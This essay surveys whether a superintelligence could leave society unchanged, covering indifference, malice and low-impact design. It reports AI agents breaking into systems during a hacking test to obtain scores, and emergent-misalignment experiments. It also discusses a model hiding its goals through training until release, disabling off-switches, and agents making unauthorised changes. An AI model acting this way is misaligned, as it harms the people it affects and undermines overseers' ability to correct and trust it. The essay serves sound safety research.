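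But the incident is poor evidence about a superintelligence. These agents were far from superintelligent, and they were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was already part of what they were trying to do. They sought information about a score, not survival or unlimited resources. An agent's motives are also hard to establish from its records, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. A more intelligent system might have recognised that the break-in would cause trouble and avoided it, or it might have broken in unnoticed.

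How hard the behaviour is to prevent depends on its cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. If so, better training might remove it, but it will be much harder to prevent if agents that pursue any goal hard enough tend to behave this way. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

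### People and ants

Writers on AI often compare a superintelligence's attitude to people with our attitude to ants. Agar (2016), in *Don’t Worry about Superintelligence*, gives the example of someone who sprays insecticide on ants in the kitchen because they are inconvenient, probably without hating them. He also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that an AI could have no feelings about you and still have another use for your atoms.

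The comparison with ants can support either side. People ignore most ants and don't try to wipe them out. But a construction company that finds a nest on the site of a planned car park will pour the concrete anyway. The same indifference could explain both, so the different outcomes must come from the situation. Four things about the situation seem to matter most.

| What matters | Ants and people | People and an indifferent superintelligence |
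|---|---|---|
| Shared resources | Most ants live where nobody wants to build | Both need land, electricity and metals |
| Scale | One house destroys a nest or two, a city thousands | One data centre affects a district, millions could affect everyone |
| Cost of avoiding harm | Moving a nest would delay the builders | Building elsewhere might be slower or more expensive |
| Threat | Ants cannot stop a builder | People can cut the power or build a rival system |

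Grace gives the example of elephants and gnats. Elephants are far more intelligent, but they have not won any contest with gnats, because they want hardly anything that gnats have. People and a superintelligence would have much more to compete for. This might not matter at a small scale, since a machine that needed one power station could build its own.

If moving a car park a few metres would save an ants' nest and cost ten dollars, a builder slightly fond of ants might pay, but a completely indifferent one would not. Making harm easy to avoid therefore protects people only from a system that cares about them at least a little. An indifferent system is deterred only if harming people would set back its own goals, for example through a fine it can't escape or the loss of something people supply.

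People can impose such costs at first, because a new superintelligence would depend on them for electricity and chips. Grace adds that a system with no property, wages or vote may find it hard to turn intelligence into power. While these limits last, even an indifferent system has good reason to cooperate. The danger would be greatest once it no longer needed people but they could still switch it off, because they would then be a threat to it and of no use. If it later became so powerful that nobody could threaten it, it would lose that reason to attack, but people could also do little to deter it from taking what they have.

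Agar thinks we are unlikely to reach that point with an unfriendly system. He expects AI to become capable of acting in the world only gradually, so early systems will be clumsy and engineers will have many chances to correct them. For example, they would soon fix a cleaning robot that rammed people. He also expects AI agents to restrain those that misbehave, as people do in a community. The July incident supports his first claim, since it exposed a fault while the systems were still fairly weak. It does not support the second, since some 700 agents joined in and one agent's refusal did not stop them.

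Another difference is that people will have made the superintelligence, whereas ants did not make us. Conitzer notes this weakness of the comparison in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, then imagines that ants had somehow got humans to serve them. In one of his stories, humans spread through the galaxy while the ants keep Earth, undisturbed and unaware that other planets exist. But these humans leave Earth to the ants because they care about protecting them, so an indifferent superintelligence would need some other reason to leave people alone.

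### When leaving would be cheaper

One such reason would be that resources take less effort to get elsewhere. Suppose a system needs 1,000 units of effort to set up in space, and then 1 more for each unit of resources it gets there. On Earth, where people defend what they have, each unit of resources takes 3 units of effort. Leaving takes less effort overall if the system needs more than 500 units of resources. A very ambitious system would therefore leave, but one with a modest goal would stay and compete with people for the little it needed.

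A superintelligence's departure from Earth would not guarantee people's safety. Before leaving, it would need Earth's mines and factories to build rockets and whatever else it wanted to take, and people might lose a great deal in the process. It might also see a risk that those left behind would build another superintelligence, which could become a serious rival. Even after leaving, it could come back for more material. Earth might become the best source if the superintelligence had used up the easiest material to get in space, or had grown so strong that taking a unit from people no longer used up 3.

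Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a system that wanted as much energy as possible could collect nearly all of the rest in space and lose almost nothing by letting Earth keep its share. Even slight concern for people would probably be enough to make it spare that share. If it had no such concern, it would leave Earth in sunlight only if blocking the light took more effort than the energy was worth.

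## Could a malicious superintelligence leave society much as it was?

An indifferent superintelligence harms people only when they are in its way, but a malicious one values the harm itself. Suppose three machines each control a town's reservoir. A careless machine lets the water turn foul because its goals have nothing to do with the town. A greedy one pipes the water away to cool its computers. A malicious one poisons the water, even though the poison costs it money and it has no use for the reservoir. A fine might persuade the careless machine to filter the water, and the greedy one might accept another source of cooling. The malicious machine is much harder to bargain with because it wants to harm the town.

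Malice can also be selective. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic desire, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want. This covers vengefulness and hatred of a particular group as well as a general wish to harm others. A machine that hated only people who had tried to switch it off would leave everyone alone until someone made such an attempt.

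### Why malice seems unlikely

Writers on AI risk usually consider malice the least likely of the three. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a machine indifferent to people would destroy them, so the danger does not depend on hatred. Most conceivable goals do not refer to people at all, whereas a goal of harming people has to refer to them and to what is bad for them. There is also little commercial demand for a malicious machine. Macé and colleagues note that even among people, a general wish to seriously harm others is rare, though a wish for revenge is very common.

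The simplest way to get a malicious superintelligence is for somebody to build one on purpose, as with Chalmers's singularity bomb. How likely this is depends on how many people could do it. If one person in a million would choose general destruction, a group of a hundred people able to build one would probably include no such person, but a group of ten million would include about ten. Wanting to destroy a particular enemy is much more common, and a single government at war could act on it.

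Training could also produce malice that nobody intended. Macé and colleagues describe four ways.

- A reputation for spite can frighten others into giving way, so training among competing agents may favour it.
- Harming others may directly improve a system's score. If one action gains a player 3 points and another costs its rival 5, a player scored on its own points will choose the first, but a player scored on its lead will choose the second.
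- A system that learns from people may copy their habit of retaliating when it does them no good.
- A harmless habit may generalise badly. Agents might learn to threaten endless punishment, for instance, and if nobody in training ever defied them, nothing would teach them that carrying out the threat was excessive.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence of bad generalisation comes from an experiment by Betley and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), roughly 20 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile, as were about 50 per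 cent of the newer GPT-4.1's. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount that GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how most of the hostility disappeared when Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. The code alone was therefore not the cause. One explanation is that the first model had learned to imitate, in all its answers, the kind of author who would slip dangerous code to an unsuspecting customer.

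Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared when they rewarded a model for wrong answers without giving it bad examples to copy. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

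*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns in four other models to web documents about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably cause the effect, but training on questions and answers written from the same content did. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking such a pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero.

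These findings weaken the argument that an AI is unlikely to be malicious because malicious goals are a tiny share of all possible goals. A model trained on many stories about villains can already imitate one, and even training on faulty code can bring out that behaviour. But a model can act like a villain without valuing harm. A system with a lasting goal of hurting people would be unlikely to give harmless answers to four questions in five unless it was hiding that goal.

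The effect may also be easy to remove, though quick repairs may be less reliable than they look. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to eliminate it from the model trained on flawed code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an even faster recovery in another model, after only 40 examples. But their safe answers were much longer than their risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they matched the lengths.

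Fine-tuning changes some models much more than others. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 sets of examples and scored the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). The average change ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear link to model size. The two newest models changed least, though the training method may have barely reached the relevant parts of the newest Qwen. The flawed code had a weak effect, producing almost no misaligned answers, averaged over the eight models, to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had made standard.

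Deception increased in every model, and with nine of the 13 sets it changed more than any other behaviour. Deception may matter more than open hostility, because a system that calls for the eradication of humanity is easy to catch.

### Too weak, deterred or waiting

A malicious superintelligence could have little effect if it lacked the means to do harm. It might have no network connection, no money and nobody who would follow its advice. Safety would then depend entirely on whoever kept it confined. If the confinement had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have a 61 per cent chance of lasting fifty years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Even a partial failure could be enough, because breaking one link can do great damage, as Jones argues about weak links.

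The system might instead be able to do harm but be deterred by the threat of punishment. The economist Henry Thompson models this in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). In his model, a machine wants zinc for making paperclips and gives no weight to the welfare of the people who own it. The machine can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can punish it, for example by limiting its electricity, but they will do so only if punishing it leaves them better off than putting up with the theft. If so, the machine expects to be punished for stealing and buys the zinc.

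Suppose trade would leave people and the machine each 10 better off. If the machine stole instead, people would end up 40 worse off if they did nothing and 30 worse off if they punished it, so they would punish it. The machine would then end up 15 worse off, so a greedy machine would prefer to trade and gain 10.

Now suppose the machine values people's losses as much as its own gains. Trade is worth nothing to it, because its gain of 10 comes with a gain of 10 for people. Theft followed by punishment loses it 15 but loses people 30, which it values at −15 + 30, or 15, so it steals. Macé and colleagues make the general point that a spiteful agent minds a mutually destructive conflict less, because it values the other side's losses. Deterrence can still work if people lose little by punishing the machine. If they could inflict the same penalty at a total loss of 5 to themselves, theft would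 be worth −10 and the malicious machine would trade.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do*, is optimistic about such stand-offs, arguing that powerful agents with different goals overwhelmingly end up cooperating, avoiding conflict or ignoring each other. But it describes agents that have power over each other, and that balance would end if the machine became strong enough to escape punishment.

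Lastly, a malicious system might wait. Macé and colleagues describe an AI that forms its goals early in training, works out that it is in training, and behaves well so that its developers will release it. Whether it then keeps waiting depends on what it would gain and on the risk of discovery. Suppose that risk is 2 per cent a year. If another year would raise its chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent, it should wait, because the risk of discovery only reduces the 60 to about 59. Once its chance has reached 98 per cent, waiting cannot help, because the same risk would reduce even certain success to 98 per cent. It could wait for ever if there were no risk of discovery and it could always do more harm later.

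A malicious superintelligence would do no deliberate harm while it waited to attack, but it would probably change society long before then. Developers don't release a machine that does nothing useful, so to win their trust it would have to do work such as designing medicines or running factories, and do it well.

### Thompson's argument about greed

In the rest of his paper, Thompson assumes that the machine is too strong for any government to punish. He argues that people could still avoid the worst outcomes, and he takes away their remaining advantages one at a time.

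He begins with several equally strong machines, each controlling its own region. A machine can seize everything in its region, but people will then move part of their production to a rival's. Or it can skim, taking little enough that they stay. Let S be what it gets in a year when it seizes everything, s what it gets each year after people have left, and T what it gets each year by skimming. If δ is the value it puts on next year's zinc compared with this year's, it will skim when:

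δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is what it would lose next year by driving people away, and the right side is what it gives up this year by holding back. With S = 100, T = 60 and s = 20, it skims if δ is at least 0.5. People still lose 60 a year, and they are protected from losing more only if a rival would take less. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. If every machine were as greedy as the local one, people would gain nothing by moving.

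Thompson next considers a single machine that rules everybody and has no rivals. It has a lasting stake in what people produce, an idea he takes from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. If it seizes everything, people have no reason to make much zinc next year. The same formula applies, except that the machine's income falls to s because people stop working, not because they leave. Thompson expects a machine with backup copies and no natural lifespan to be patient, so it would tax people rather than ruin them. It might also promise to keep its tax low to encourage them to produce more. He warns that designing AI to be short-sighted for safety could make a powerful system more predatory.

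People would pay this tax and get nothing in return. Thompson acknowledges that the model also fits slavery, where an owner provides food, education and medical care when these increase output. The owner would likewise avoid torture to the extent that it reduced output.

In the harshest version, the machine has only one chance to take anything and no stake in what happens afterwards. People can still refuse to produce more than they need to survive, and the machine cannot steal zinc that nobody has made, so it has to pay in advance. Suppose the zinc would be worth 50 to it on delivery, and it could gain 40 now by spending its time on something else. It will pay in advance if it values a later gain at 80 per cent or more of an immediate one. Otherwise it ignores people, who stay at subsistence level.

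Thompson concludes that full predation requires three conditions at once: people cannot punish the machine, they cannot leave, and the machine is impatient. This usefully corrects the idea that a strong machine with different goals must destroy us. But the argument depends heavily on the machine wanting something that people produce. Thompson expects it would because of comparative advantage. Even if the machine could make zinc better than we can, its time might be worth more on other work.

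*But why would the AI kill us?* raises the objection that a capable enough AI could replace us with better trading partners. If the land that feeds one miner could power robots that dig ten times as much zinc, a greedy AI would do better with the robots. Refusing to work would not protect people either if the AI wanted the land.

### Greed, malice and taxes

Thompson's machine takes less than it could because ruining people would reduce its own income. A malicious machine has less reason to hold back, since it also values the ruin. Suppose people produce 100(1 − t) when the tax rate is t, because they work less as taxes rise. The machine collects 100t(1 − t), and people keep 100(1 − t)². A greedy machine chooses t to maximize revenue, while a malicious one also values how far people fall below the 100 they would keep untaxed.

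| Ruler | Tax rate | Revenue | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds people's loss half as much as it values its own revenue | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Greedy, with no interest in people's loss | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Values people's loss as much as its own revenue | 75% | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| Values people's loss nine times as much | 95% | 4.75 | 0.25 |

The malicious ruler, who values both equally, accepts a quarter less revenue than the greedy ruler to leave people with a quarter as much. If people needed 10 to survive, they would live under the greedy ruler but starve under the malicious one.

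Thompson's three later models weaken in different ways if the machine values people's losses as much as its own gains. Suppose people lose 100 in any year when the machine seizes everything, 60 in any year when it skims or taxes, and 70 in each year after they move to a rival. Suppose also that a deal on credit would leave them 20 better off.

| What restrains greed | When it works against greed | When it works against equal malice |
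|---|---|---|
| Rivals to flee to | δ is at least 0.5 | δ is at least about 0.73 |
| A lasting stake in human output | δ is at least 0.5 | Never |
| Withheld output | A later gain is worth at least 80% of one now | Never |

Rivals still give people some protection, because those who escape suffer less, and the malicious machine dislikes that. A lasting stake gives no protection with these numbers. Seizing everything is worth 200 to the machine in the first year and 120 in every later year, while taxing is worth 120 every year, so no amount of patience makes taxing better. Withholding output also fails to protect people. Even with no delay, a deal worth 50 that makes people 20 better off is worth only 30 to the machine, because it counts their gain as a loss, and it can get 40 elsewhere.

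People might be able to buy off a malicious machine, since it would value both its own gain and their loss. If it weighed the two equally, a payment of 50 units would be worth as much to it as doing them 100 units of harm with no gain or loss to itself. But they would need some reason to believe that it would keep its word and not demand more.

Patience could even make a malicious superintelligence more harmful. If it wants people to suffer, it may prefer to keep them alive, and the longer it expects to last, the more suffering it can cause. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale is comparable to the risk of extinction in severity and probability.

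### Does catastrophe count as a Singularity?

In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Wynne and Derr treat extinction as one version of the Singularity. In the benign version, machines become able to produce everything and scarcity ends. In the "less benign" one, machines become malevolent and humanity eventually dies out. Wynne and Derr draw both as hypothetical lines on a chart of American living standards, but find little evidence that either deserves much weight.

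Whether extinction counts as a Singularity depends on what the word means. If a Singularity requires self-improvement or runaway growth, the term would not cover a case in which people build a superintelligence by slow, ordinary engineering and it conquers or kills them without either.

| Sense of "Singularity" | Conquest | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A feedback loop in AI research | No | No |
| A quantity that becomes infinite | No | No |
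| Much faster economic growth | No | No |
| Earlier expectations stop being a guide | Yes | Arguable |

Whether extinction would count as a Singularity is arguable, because Vinge had in mind a new kind of world, comparable to the rise of human life. A machine that killed everyone and then stopped would be more like an asteroid impact. Everyone's plans would fail, but an empty planet is easier to predict than an inhabited one. If a Singularity requires both the feedback loop and the change in society, neither case counts. Either would still leave society very far from what it would have been without the machine.

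A malicious superintelligence could also prevent a Singularity without any visible upheaval. It could secretly ruin every promising trial of a cancer drug and every attempt at cheaper energy, so that life in 2100 was much as it is today. Nobody would notice a dramatic change, but the machine would still be affecting society by constantly holding back progress that would otherwise have given people the drugs and the energy.

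## Could a superintelligence be built to have almost no effect?

In the cases considered so far, a superintelligence left society alone because of its circumstances or the goals it happened to have. Its builders could also deliberately try to limit its effects. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe the aim as getting a system to do its task and "do nothing else", and warn that this is hard to define precisely. Some proposals avoid the difficulty by restricting what the system can do or what goals it has. Others try to measure how much it changes the world and penalise it accordingly.

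### Machines that only answer questions

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine an "Oracle AI", which acts only by answering questions. It could explain how to make a better battery but not run the factory. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

Even a perfectly isolated oracle could affect the world through the answers people read. If companies build a battery it designed, it will have changed the energy industry. It might also choose answers that persuade its keepers to give it more freedom. Allowing it to answer only "yes" or "no" would make persuasion harder, but twenty such answers are enough to pick out one molecule from a million, and that molecule could be a new antibiotic or a poison.

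### Predictors without goals

An oracle may still have goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI", meaning one that would not pursue goals in the world.

Removing goals from a predictor is harder than it sounds, because a forecast can cause the event it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 99 per cent chance of failing if a trusted system forecasts failure, because depositors will rush to withdraw their money, and a 5 per cent chance if the system forecasts safety. The system can be well calibrated either way. But its best expected Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.01 if it forecasts failure and about 0.05 if it forecasts safety. A system that chose forecasts to get the best score would therefore forecast failure and almost certainly cause the bank to fail, even if it had no goal of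 harming the bank.

Bengio and colleagues suggest training the system on a fixed objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world, so that it gains nothing from the effects of its forecasts. As a further precaution, they suggest restricting it to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the forecast.

Neither precaution is meant to stop the system from having an effect. Bengio and colleagues want society to benefit from AI innovation, and one use they foresee is helping people build superintelligent AI more safely. A predictor with no goals could therefore supply the ideas for an intelligence explosion.

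### Goals that stop early

A builder who wants a system with goals could give it modest ones, but a modest goal doesn't rule out drastic plans. The tea-making robot that needs only a 99 per cent chance of success can stop once it has made the tea. However, that threshold doesn't limit how much the robot may do to reach it. Buying a tea company could also get the tea made, and nothing in the goal favours the smaller plan.

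Quantilization, which means choosing at random among the better plans instead of taking the best, gives some protection. Suppose a system has a list of a million plans that people might plausibly make, and the highest-scoring one would be catastrophic. A system that always takes the highest-scoring plan will choose it, while one that picks at random from the top 1 per cent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. But over 10,000 independent decisions like this, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 per cent. Quantilization also provides no way to measure side effects, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.

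Another restriction is to give the system a goal that covers only its present step. If its only goal is a high score for its current answer, it has no reason to collect resources for later or to use today's answer to get easier questions tomorrow. Its builders could even limit the goal to the next hour and leave the answer unopened until the hour is over, so that the system would gain nothing from the reader's reaction. But such a system also has no reason to avoid later harm. If its task is to catch as many fish as possible today, it has no reason to leave any for next year. Thompson's warning that short-sighted machines may be more predatory applies here too.

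### Penalties for changing the world

Modest goals limit a system's reasons to act, but they put no limit on how much an action changes. Impact measures try to do this directly. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give a system the following quantity to maximise:

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets the penalty's weight. The design caps u but not R, so that no amount of success can outweigh an unlimited impact.

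R measures the AI's effect by comparing the world in which it is switched on with the world in which it never was. To give the second case a real probability, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The system then estimates how likely various futures are in each case. Since it cannot compare every atom, they would describe each future by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. They hope that a system could not gain much power without changing some of these facts.

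The penalty applies only to effects the system can predict. If it makes breakfast for an undecided voter, and the choice of apricots over biscuits happens to decide a very close election, that does not count as a high impact, because countless other small things could also have decided it.

This is nearly a formula for social inertness, but it misses some effects. The machine exists in both of the worlds that R compares, so R leaves out the money and materials used to build it and some of the effects of its fame. Armstrong and Levinstein would keep the AI in a sealed box mainly so that nobody outside could tell whether it was running.

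Other researchers measure impact by what the system could still do afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues penalise a system for putting possible states of the world out of its own reach. Their measure, relative reachability, is:

d = (1/N) · Σ max(B(s) − C(s), 0)

N is the number of possible states. B(s) is how easily the system could reach state s from the baseline, the situation used for comparison, and C(s) is how easily it could reach s from its present situation. Both run from 0 to 1. If there are 1,000 states and breaking a vase puts 200 of them permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.2. The system should walk round the vase, since the detour loses it little reward, but still break eggs when someone asks for an omelette, because there is no other way to earn the reward.

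Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the system a set of extra goals, which may be random, and adjust its reward for an action a like this:

R′(a) = R(a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|

R(a) is the ordinary reward, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(a) is how well the system could achieve extra goal i after taking action a. The sum is how much the action changes the system's ability to achieve these extra goals, compared with doing nothing, and λ sets the penalty for each unit of change. In practice, Turner and colleagues also divide the sum by a scaling factor.

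These penalties count gains in a system's abilities as well as losses. If they counted only losses, a system about to be shut down could disable its off-switch without penalty, because staying on would count as a gain. Penalizing gains also discourages the power-seeking that makes indifferent systems dangerous.

### Setting the penalty

Suppose a system has three options. It can do nothing, for a reward of 0 and a change of 0. It can answer a question, for a reward of 10 and a change of 4. Or it can carry out a vast plan, for a reward of 50 and a change of 100. Its adjusted rewards depend on λ:

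| λ | Do nothing | Answer | Vast plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 9.6 | 40 | Vast plan |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | −50 | Answer |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −250 | Do nothing |

The vast plan scores higher than the answer when 50 − 100λ is more than 10 − 4λ, or when λ is below about 0.42. The answer scores higher than doing nothing when λ is below 2.5. The builder therefore has to set λ between about 0.42 and 2.5 to get a system that answers questions without carrying out the vast plan.

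With these figures, that range disappears once the vast plan is worth 250 or more. If the plan were worth 500, the system would choose it at any λ below 5 and do nothing at any λ above 5. It would never answer the question, because the vast plan would bring more reward per unit of change. Armstrong and Levinstein's upper bound on u guards against this. If no result could be worth more than 12, the system would answer at any λ between about 0.02 and 2.5.

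Builders would not know these numbers beforehand. They could start with a very high penalty and lower it until the system did something, but Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. A million small reductions might have no effect, and the next might make the system dangerous without it first being useful.

### Tests in small worlds

Researchers have tested these measures mainly in simple simulations. Turner and colleagues used five small grids in which an agent had up to 20 moves to earn its reward.

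| What the agent should avoid | AUP | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Bumping into a person | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Disabling its off-switch | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

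The extra goals were random, yet as few as five produced cautious behaviour. Turner and colleagues attribute the failures of relative reachability to its baseline and to its ignoring gains in ability, not to the idea of counting states. Experiments in a revised version of Krakovna and colleagues' paper support the point about the baseline, since both measures passed tests with a vase, a box and a dish of sushi when they used a better baseline.

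The system also became inactive in the grids. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, but it ended the run, and the agent's resulting inability to do anything else counted as a change of 1. The adjusted reward for reaching the goal was therefore 1 − λ, so the agent never finished its task when λ was above 1.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved AUP to a much larger world. They used SafeLife, a set of games that Wainwright and Eckersley built on Conway's Game of Life and described in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns of cells. It loses none for disturbing the green cells nearby, so the researchers can see how much damage it does when nobody has told it not to. A single extra goal, which the system generated from its own random exploration, was enough to get these results:

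| Task | Side effects compared with an agent without a penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns among cells that appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder method, which penalized any difference from the starting position, led to fewer side effects than AUP in some of the games where little moved by itself. In games where new cells kept appearing, it made the agent wander about and usually earn no reward. With AUP, the agent stopped moving altogether when Turner and colleagues raised λ far enough.

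These games have billions of possible states, but the agent was learning only one kind of task, with one obvious kind of damage. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed the field in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They found the early results promising for some types of side effect, but important problems were still unsolved.

### Language-model agents

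AUP is hard to apply to a language model because someone would have to work out how well the model could achieve each extra goal after every possible action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces those calculations with judgments. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure while five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored every available action on a different concern, such as honesty or fairness. The penalty for an action was the total difference between its scores and those of the safest available action.

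They also adjusted λ automatically. With a target of one avoidable ethical violation in ten steps, λ rises by 0.09 after a step with one violation and falls by 0.01 after a clean step, so it stays level on average only when the system is on target. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps each.

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
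| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The rewards in the last two rows differ by much less than the variation between runs, so a loose target does not seem to have lowered the reward in this game. But the method controls how often a system does something wrong, not how large an effect it has on the world. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes, which matter most with a superintelligence.

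*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures something closer to everyday side effects. The researchers gave 11 language models 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change the models made with those the user had authorised. The models completed 89 per cent of the tasks but made unauthorised changes in 15 per cent of the runs. For example, an agent might reply to a customer, as requested, then comment on an internal ticket about the same problem. The share of runs with unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. When the researchers told three of the models to confirm before acting, unauthorised changes fell by 52 to 71 per cent, but task completion fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

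A list of authorised changes works only if somebody can write it in advance, which is possible for an office but not for curing cancer. Such a list also doesn't limit how large the effects are, since a single authorised email could close a factory.

### Compared with what?

Every impact measure needs a baseline, and each of the obvious ones can give a system a reason to do something strange.

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the system started. In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi test, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored. Agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt to prevent a change that would have happened anyway. A superintelligence with the same penalty might try to stop elections, births and inventions. Like the malicious machine that secretly ruined drug trials, it would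 have an enormous effect while society looked unchanged.

Comparing the world with one in which the system never acted solves that problem but creates another. If a machine cures a patient who would otherwise have died, the patient's survival is a difference from the baseline. If the penalty lasts as long as that difference, the machine has a reason to collect its reward for the cure and then let the patient die. The agents that rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt did the same thing.

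AUP instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so each change counts only once, but this can miss delayed effects. In the off-switch test, an agent has two chances to disable the switch before it is shut down. If it does nothing at the first chance, it can still use the second, so disabling the switch at the first seems to change very little. For an agent that values each future step at 99.6 per cent of the one before, Turner and colleagues' formula gives a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250. They fixed this by simulating several steps ahead, but that requires a good model of the world.

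Doing nothing may also cause serious harm. Krakovna and colleagues describe a system driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the system did nothing, so a penalty measured against doing nothing would not increase if the system spilled coffee over the seats. The same problem would arise with a superintelligence that ran a country's power grid, because almost anything it did would seem mild compared with the blackout that inaction would cause.

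*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead proposes rewarding the system for keeping future tasks possible, without giving it a reason to interfere with changes already under way. How well this prevents side effects depends on which future tasks the designers include.

### What the measures miss

AUP and relative reachability both measure impact by what the system itself could do next. This is often a fair guide, since breaking a vase, for example, removes options for people as well as for the system. But closing a village's only school might not change a machine's abilities at all. Armstrong and Levinstein instead use billions of facts about the world, though they accept that a superintelligence could think of loopholes that people cannot. It might find an important change that leaves all those facts the same.

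The system also calculates its own penalty. If it altered the part of itself that estimates probabilities, the penalty might shrink even as the system's effects grew. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that it would avoid such a change, because a system committed to low impact would try to preserve that commitment in its future versions. They do not find this argument fully reassuring.

A million systems might together transform a country even if each caused only a small change that its penalty allowed. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each system indifferent to what the others do, but they call this a patch, not a proof that nothing else can go wrong.

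### Useful or inert

The main difficulty, which better measurement would not remove, is that people want a superintelligence to change something. Even an answer has an effect if people act on it. Suppose a town plans to build a bridge at its northern site, and there is a 30 per cent chance that an oracle would show the southern site to be £10 million cheaper. Asking is worth £3 million on average, and all of that value comes from the cases in which the town changes its plan. If the town would build in the north whatever the oracle said, the answer would have no effect and no value beyond satisfying curiosity.

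Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this, and say that people really want a low *negative* impact. They fear that some systems may have no safe setting, because the mere news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy and the future of AI. Such a system would have to do nothing or have a large impact. They therefore look for ways to allow chosen effects.

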